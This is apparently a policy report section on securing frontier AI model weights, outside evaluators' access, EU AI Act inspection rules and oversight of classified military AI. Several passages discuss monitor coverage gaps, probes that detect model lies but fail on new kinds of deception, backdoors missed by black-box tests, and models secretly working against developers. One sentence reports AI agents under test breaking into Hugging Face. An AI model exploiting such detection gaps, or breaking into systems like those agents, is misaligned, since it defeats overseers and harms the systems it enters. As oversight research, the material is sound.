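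A control can also stop working after it has passed a test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog rud.is about the company's document, describes an 11-month failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the outside workers who rate Claude's answers ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The unfiltered traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so the fault did not show in the logs. A daily automated test request designed to trigger the filters would have exposed it almost at once.

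Other controls work as designed but cover too little. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2% of some internal traffic from AI models using tools. If a monitor picks 0.2% of exchanges at random, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one exchange of a 100-exchange attack. An assessor should ask what share of activity a monitor checks, as well as how often it detects attacks in the activity it checks.

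### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A Reuters account in Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters couldn't verify it. The Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and are well below what they would need against China.

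At that level, the companies may stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. The rating describes a weakness, but ynet, an Israeli news site, notes there is no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

Neither company disputes the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter requiring cooperation between government and industry.

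In August, Anthropic had already conceded that its protections have limits. According to rud.is, an appendix to its risk report says they are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to stop that second group. The admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating because Anthropic is in a position to know its own weaknesses, but its statement about competitors deserves less weight.

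Anthropic's own pages support the part about insiders. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers readers to the August report for details of its monitoring, and its policy page records when the company narrowed its promise. The protections follow a standard called ASL-3, from the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) introduced to match safeguards to a model's capabilities. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

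ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which does cover insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

The August appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Withholding the caveats is sensible, because a list of exceptions would help a thief, but the public can't tell whether two-person approval applies to everyone. Only someone with the full text and permission to run tests could find out.

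The report also describes a breach in April 2026, when contractors at data-labelling companies used a software flaw to get a credential for several models, including Mythos Preview, giving them access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries most that someone used the access to train an imitation.

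### What stronger security costs

According to Rosen, better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, and these measures could slow development. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day waiting for approvals, the company loses 250 hours of work a day, equal to the work of about 31 full-time employees.

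Anthropic has disclosed some of what it gave up to strengthen its protections. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. As a result, fewer people and programs had standing access to weights and customer data, and the computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default.

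OpenAI made similar changes in 2025, after it said that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* describes fingerprint readers at OpenAI's offices, fewer staff with access to new algorithms, and required approval for outside connections. The article cites the Financial Times and does not estimate how much these changes slowed research.

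Fully isolated networks have the most uncertain effect on productivity. In May 2026 the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic tracks its safety goals, said that after early discussions the company was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October Anthropic had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security rules and was running work in them to measure the lost productivity. It hadn't focused on physical security of the same standard, so the results will understate the full loss. It planned to run some trained models in isolated environments soon.

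The roadmap also sets a target of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. This is a weak public test because outsiders can't check the list and the wording lets the company choose which items to miss.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and started training sensitive models on isolated clusters. An isolated cluster may still have some outside connections, so training on one doesn't show that the company has solved the problem it described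 in May.

When the Financial Times story appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson described the delay as a security measure, according to ynet. But Amodei had given a broader reason, including making the model's behaviour match human values more closely. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay. Six weeks is therefore an upper estimate of the time lost to protecting the weights on that occasion, unless Anthropic extends the delay, as Amodei said it might.

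### Who should set the pace

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen emphasized help from governments, which have classified intelligence about foreign hackers, as well as specialists who know how to stop them. A company can't buy either on the open market.

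Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that strong security should be compulsory, because companies that wait for a clear commercial reason will start too late. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. Arnold also rejects Amodei's earlier proposal that the law should mainly require companies to disclose their safety tests and plans, since disclosure would tell the public about a weak defence without strengthening it.

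Competition is another reason for a common rule, because a company that accepts slower research on its own may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights even against malicious insiders with high levels of access, but says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Amodei now argues that only law can secure wide compliance.

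Supporters of lighter regulation reply that companies already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property and keep it from China. They expect export controls on chips and faster American innovation to do more than regulation to keep the United States ahead. Companies also know things about their own systems that they can't safely explain to a regulator, as RAND accepts, and an official checklist could tie them to defences that attackers have learned to beat. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, discusses automated AI research more broadly. It supports some government preparation but warns that badly designed rules could put cautious companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few large ones.

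The disagreement is largely about who a theft would harm. A company loses revenue if someone steals its model, but it doesn't bear all the harm if the thief removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack hospitals or power grids. Acting in its own interest, it will therefore spend less on security than the public would want, even if its managers are careful and honest. That is a good argument for requiring some security measures, but not for requiring SL5 now, when the people drafting the standard don't yet know whether parts of it can work.

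SL3 is a more reasonable legal minimum. RAND has specified the controls and thinks companies can introduce them within a year. For SL5, a government could require the preparations that take longest, share intelligence and help with vetting, but wait to activate the full standard until models are dangerous enough to justify the cost. Both rules would need outside testers, because a company in a hurry to train its next model has a reason to approve its own controls.

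## Access for regulators and outside evaluators

An outside tester can judge only what the company shows them. Before an inspection, the two sides must agree on how much of the model the tester may examine, for how long, and what the tester may publish. European law now lets one regulator demand almost complete access. Elsewhere, access depends mainly on agreements that the AI companies help write.

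### What each level of access reveals

Evaluators classify access by how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets them observe and change all of the internals.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these depths with the information and time that evaluators get, and defines three access levels for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack.

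| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information and time | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question it, read its written reasoning, test versions without safety training, switch off safety filters | Outline of training topics, system prompt, details of safeguards; at least 20 working days | Dangerous answers and ways round the safeguards |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see word probabilities, change how it picks words, and retrain it on the evaluator's own examples | Also the methods behind the company's own tests; at least 20 working days | Clues to the model's size and design |
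| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change its internal signals, and examine the safety filters directly | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Training methods, and possibly parts of the weights |

Black-box testing, in which evaluators see only a model's answers, finds obvious problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator needs to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator who can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can read the 1-in-10,000 rate from a single query.

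Retraining can help evaluators find abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a request it could still fulfil, and a little retraining on the evaluator's examples can remove the refusal. With white-box access, evaluators can also look for internal patterns that accompany lying, or search for ways to make the model misbehave by slightly changing its internal signals.

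The same data also helps people steal models. A language model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If that list has 8,000 numbers, someone who collects slightly more than 8,000 complete sets of scores can find its length with ordinary linear algebra, because every further set is a combination of the earlier ones. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Nicholas Carlini and others that used word probabilities to work out this kind of detail. With full white-box access, an attacker might also recover some of the weights.

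The remaining risk depends on how the company provides access. Evaluators can run many white-box tests on the company's own servers, through software that returns results without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire, on-site reading rooms, and a record of every file an evaluator opens. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies today, based largely on inspections in other industries. The comparison is imperfect because stolen weights, unlike a leaked bank file, give the thief a working copy of the system.

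The length of evaluators' access matters as much as its depth. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their legal duties, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is long enough to run existing tests but rarely to design new ones or repeat one that failed.

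The Code also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods, though the Code leaves room for other readings. They also warn that one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, black-box tests may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off, even if the evaluator has the whole training set.

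### Measuring how much access an audit needs

Charnock and colleagues based their levels on published research and expert opinion. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access by experiment. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit models. They varied how much of a model each probe could access, its query limit and its size, then compared its results with the known correct answers.

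A neural network processes data in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At first, the probes used only the model's answer. They then also used the score or probabilities behind it, and then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

| | Unfairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer pass on the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
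| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries allowed | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of deeper access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Detection score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Nearest hidden layer adds 0.13 to the detection score; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |

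The detection score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect detection gives a score of 1.

The unfairness test measured the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 70% of men and 55% of women, the gap is 0.15. Deeper access barely improved the estimates, but larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is a small sample. In the lender example, comparing the approval rates of 50 men and 50 women typically gives an error of about 0.1. With 5,000 of each, the error is typically about 0.01.

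In the manipulation test, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might reject an applicant but send the auditor the approval it gave someone similar. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute so that the model was about equally confident in both answers. A probe that saw only the predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. On average, the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details that later layers discard. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more made little difference.

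The lie detection tests used Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, whose weights anyone can download. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and judged the same statement correctly without that instruction. A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Probes that used only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a legal minimum for access that suits one model could be too low for auditing another.

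Those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, where models gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra training data usually made the probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of the old kind. Inspectors therefore can't rely on access to more layers alone to detect unfamiliar forms of deception.

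The experiments have several limitations. The small classifiers had only five inputs and learned from synthetic data, so they may be a poor guide to frontier models. The probes learned from more than a thousand similar models, or up to 3,000 transcripts, with known answers, and a real inspector rarely has such data. The probes also couldn't base a question on the previous answer, read internal documents or interview staff. The main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, while an inspector may get only one attempt. However, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access.

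The dishonest developer in the experiment handed over hidden layers from the substitute input. A developer who forged them to fit the original query would be harder to catch. None of the three tasks involved looking for an unspecified problem. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise that did, in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, but a team that could only send queries did not.

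The results are still a good reason to decide what an inspection is for before arguing about access. An authority that wants to check a hiring system for bias may learn more from 10,000 queries than from the weights, with much less risk to the owner. But if it suspects the company of sending false answers, it has to see inside the system.

### What the European Commission can demand

*Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on two grounds. The Commission's AI Office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It may also investigate serious risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The office may hold talks with the provider before requesting access. The request must state its legal basis,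 purpose, reasons and deadline, and a provider that refuses can be fined.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets programs query the model) and access to source code, but leaves the details to later rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out those details in July. The Commission may demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the servers that host it. It may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using it. Its access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. This goes beyond AL3, which covers a model's internal signals but not the company's servers.

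The main limit is that the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The provider may not impose technical constraints that seriously hamper the work. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, so a provider can't nominally comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

### Inspections without logs

The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to disable logs that could record the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the inspectors' questions, learn what they suspect, and then adjust the model, block similar questions or prepare false answers.

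Turning off access logs during an inspection would remove one of the basic defences against theft. If someone stole an inspector's login while the logs were off, they could have access to the weights and the servers, and the company might have no record of what they copied. If the weights later turned up elsewhere, neither the company nor the inspectors could show that the inspectors weren't responsible. Missing records would also make it harder to trace a fault if the inspectors had changed the running system.

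The clause allows a safer arrangement, because it covers only logs that could track the Commission's access, and only as far as necessary. The company could still measure how much data leaves the building, which would reveal the theft of a multi-terabyte file without revealing what the inspectors asked. The servers could also keep a full, encrypted record of the inspection, with the key split between the Commission and a court. The company couldn't read the record, but the Commission and the court could open it together if something went missing.

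Article 2 of the regulation, which contains the clause, doesn't require any such substitute. The Commission would have to write it into the conditions for each inspection, and it probably should whenever the inspectors can reach the weights. The clause also relies on the provider's honesty, since a company that controls the servers could claim to have disabled the logs and keep a hidden copy. Attestation by the servers' hardware could help the inspectors check this claim.

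### Secrecy rules and a stricter test for source code

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with the company or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but people with the most experience inside AI companies may find it hardest to show they are independent. A company can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

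Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. The EU treaties also bind them to professional secrecy. The Commission must assess an expert's security before the appointment and may dismiss the expert if that security later proves inadequate. But the regulation's article on experts doesn't set a minimum level such as SL3. A model is only as secure as its least protected copy, so experts should normally work on the provider's machines.

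The regulation also protects secrets if the Commission moves towards a fine. The accused company may see the evidence, which could include another company's secrets. The Commission can allow only named outside lawyers and technical experts to see the unredacted documents, and can make them read the files at its offices. They cannot be employees of the accused company, and they must tell the Commission if they join it, or another company in the same markets, within three years of the end of the investigation.

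The AI Act is more cautious about source code when national authorities check high-risk AI systems, such as some used in policing and border control. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation, training data and test data they need for their tasks. The authorities get the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. They must keep what they obtain confidential.

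Trying less intrusive methods first is sensible for many inspections, including checks for unfair treatment, where Goyal and colleagues found little benefit from seeing inside the system. It works less well if the authority suspects that the provider's data or documents are false. The authority could argue that such evidence is insufficient, but the provider might dispute this and delay the inspection. For general-purpose models, the Commission can ask for the code without first exhausting other tests.

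### Voluntary inspections before October

Outside the EU, the most detailed inspections have mostly been voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked under several different agreements in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it saw five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

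OpenAI had more control over a test in June. METR (2026) examined its GPT-5.6 Sol model through an API, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers couldn't tell whether the approval process had changed the account.

After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July, the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue only seven questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, didn't require the incident to be reported, because its narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves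 out a model's behaviour during an evaluation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had two days at first, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Three people working for six days makes 18 days of work, less than one evaluator would get in the Code's 20-day period. More records would not have helped much without more time to read them, because the researchers already had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They did so even though they considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

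### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies later agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices for longer. They had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish their evidence and reasoning.

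Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space, and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information, or the model's architecture. The last exclusion is a drawback because a model's design can affect its risks, but design ideas are also among the hardest secrets to protect.

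Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some details. METR is in the highest tier, which gives similar publication rights and much wider access.

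OpenAI's programme, announced in November, involves four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

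Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so Goodfire's work could show whether AL3 is practical. But the company has published few details of its access, which would make the result hard for others to judge.

Outside evaluators now get considerably more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. The nonprofit's staff can read a model's unedited reasoning, many past test transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

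Critics say OpenAI has given evaluators less access than it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to the NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

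OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones is harsher about the programme, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. thezvi is fairer in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to allow, but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

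### Who decides what the public reads

An evaluator who finds a serious problem also needs to be able to publish it. The agreements differ most on this point.

| Inspection | May the evaluator publish without approval? | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | No | OpenAI reviewed the whole post |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Published, after possible redactions | Any non-public information |
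| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Narrowly defined details |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, after possible redactions | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, after possible redactions | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, which discourages Anthropic from using redactions to hide embarrassing findings.

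Apollo has some of the same protection. The terms that thezvi quotes don't let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The restriction guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but it could also block a warning that only one person could give.

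The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or never release it, and that model may be its most dangerous. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers and can press them to act, but the public will have to rely on the committee. Transluce will at least publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It would be useful to require such a list from every evaluator.

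### Proposals in the US Congress

Federal law could replace some of these private agreements. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set audit requirements for frontier AI companies. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December that the act was one of three major proposals in Congress and that none had yet become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

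### The dispute over wide access

Companies argue that every extra person with access is another target for spies and thieves. They can't take back a trade secret once an evaluator has learned it, and evaluators who work for several companies may pass on ideas without meaning to. Some findings, such as a reliable way round a safety filter, would be dangerous to publish. Inspections also take up skilled employees' time and can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, therefore wants the timing and depth of outside assessments to depend on the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the level of risk.

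Evaluators reply that, to judge a model's risks, they often need the information companies most want to protect. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has, including training code and simulation tools. Von Arx adds that conversations with employees help evaluators find their own blind spots. Without these conversations, an evaluator may test a safeguard thoroughly and never learn that one team has permission to bypass it.

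The security objection is weaker if evaluators work on company machines under the same controls as staff. Assume again that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised. Adding six evaluators to a list of 20 people raises the yearly risk from about 2.0% to 2.6% if one compromised person is enough, and from 0.02% to 0.03% if two must act together. The increase is small, although a foreign intelligence service might try especially hard to recruit an evaluator who works inside several AI companies. The risk is much greater if evaluators take copies away or work without logs.

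Secrecy is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. An evaluator can read a training recipe on a company computer and report only whether it creates a particular danger. It is also reasonable to screen evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest. It is harder to justify letting a company choose which employees evaluators may interview, because the evaluator and the employee are both already on site and bound by confidentiality. A company might still want to protect an unrelated project, but it could keep that subject out of the interview and still make the employee available.

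Independence is harder to secure than access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, beyond the computing, equipment and office space it needs. Even with these measures, evaluators still depend on the company's goodwill. The European Commission can appoint its own experts and return without an invitation, but those experts may know much less about how the company works.

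## Oversight of classified AI systems

The European Commission can't inspect military AI systems because Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in war. The exclusion doesn't extend to other uses, so if an army lends its image-recognition software to the police, the Act covers the police use. The Commission can also inspect a general-purpose model that its developer sells to the public, but not what an army does with it.

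Military and intelligence agencies answer mainly to inspectors from their own governments, who have a harder job than civil regulators. The inspectors need security clearances, which the agency they inspect may control, and they often can't publish what they find. Even the people who run an AI model may be unable to explain its output.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination of secrecy and opaque software the "double black box". The argument, which Deeks summarises in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, runs as follows:

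1. Governments make national security decisions in secret, so voters rely on legislators, judges and inspectors to check those decisions for them.
2. These people already struggle. Congress has few expert staff and gets most of its information from the executive branch. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, and then usually defer to the executive.
3. Many AI models are opaque too. Users and even programmers generally can't tell why a model made a particular recommendation.
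4. When an agency uses such a model in a secret process, outsiders can't see the decision and insiders can't fully explain it. An official who wants to answer a committee honestly may not know why the software ranked one building above another.
5. It therefore becomes harder to establish whether a decision was lawful and sensible, what justified it, and who is responsible if it was wrong.

Deeks argues that secrecy encourages carelessness and groupthink even among honest officials, because nobody with a different outlook is there to object.

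*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture by Deeks, whose main remedy is a law modelled on the one for covert action. The covert action law requires the President to approve each secret operation and report it to Congress. Under Deeks's proposal, the President would have to approve high-risk uses of AI in the same way. If Congress can't agree on that, Deeks would at least make agencies report how they use AI, and would set up a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Agency lawyers would review AI tools before anyone used them. Deeks also hopes that allies and technology companies will restrain the government somewhat, since it needs their help.

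In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) accepts the diagnosis but doubts that some of the remedies would work. The covert-action law deals with separate operations, each with a start and an approval. AI that supports battlefield command may run all day, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs to hear about. US Central Command hit 13,000 targets in Iran between 28 February and 6 April 2026. If AI helped with all of them, Congress would have received about 350 notices a day under a rule that required one for each target. A rule that covered only strikes that killed civilians would produce far fewer notices, but they would all come after the deaths.

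Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff could evaluate information about AI systems if they received it, and expects little restraint from companies that promote military AI and warn against regulation. Anthropic is a partial exception because it refused to allow the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, which led to a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to its competitors, so one company's refusal is a weak check.

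Patel would put more weight on publication. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, and Congress could make them publish unclassified summaries. Congress set a precedent in surveillance law when it made the government review important secret court rulings for release. The published rulings, though partly redacted, showed the public how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules.

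### Who can look inside in the United States

To inspect a classified AI system, an oversight body needs the legal right to do so, and its staff need security clearances and a place on the programme's access list. The executive branch controls both the clearances and the list. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left the merits of clearance decisions largely to the executive, so an outside expert who fails to get a clearance has little chance on appeal. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which are compartments with extra rules and their own access lists.

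Members of Congress don't need clearances, because their office entitles them to classified information, but their staff do. Each year the Pentagon must report on its special access programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The Secretary of Defense can leave details out of the report on national security grounds and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Those eight people may have nobody with technical training to consult.

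Some legislators don't use the access they have. Early in the Iran war, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, couldn't say whether a person always approved AI-assisted strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," Rogers told reporters, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, wanted much more information. But minority members can usually only request it, since subpoenas normally need the approval of the chair or a majority. Democrats will have subpoena power from January 2027, after winning the midterm elections.

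Inspectors general investigate agencies from within the executive branch. The Pentagon's inspector general has a broad legal right to the department's records, but the Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation involving operational plans or intelligence if the Secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. The President can also replace an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

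Federal judges don't need a security clearance, but people harmed by a classified system rarely learn enough to sue. If they do sue, the government can withhold evidence by claiming that it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court upheld such a claim in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the disputed document, an Air Force report on a bomber crash that killed three civilian engineers. When the report became public about half a century later, it contained much about poor maintenance and very little about the secret equipment on board.

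The government needs approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for some kinds of surveillance, so the court can review them without waiting for a lawsuit. It also regularly reviews the rules of a programme that targeted nearly 300,000 people abroad in 2024. Deeks expects the court to ask for an AI system's training data and error rates when the government seeks permission to monitor someone. Patel isn't sure it would, and suggests that Congress require agencies to supply this information.

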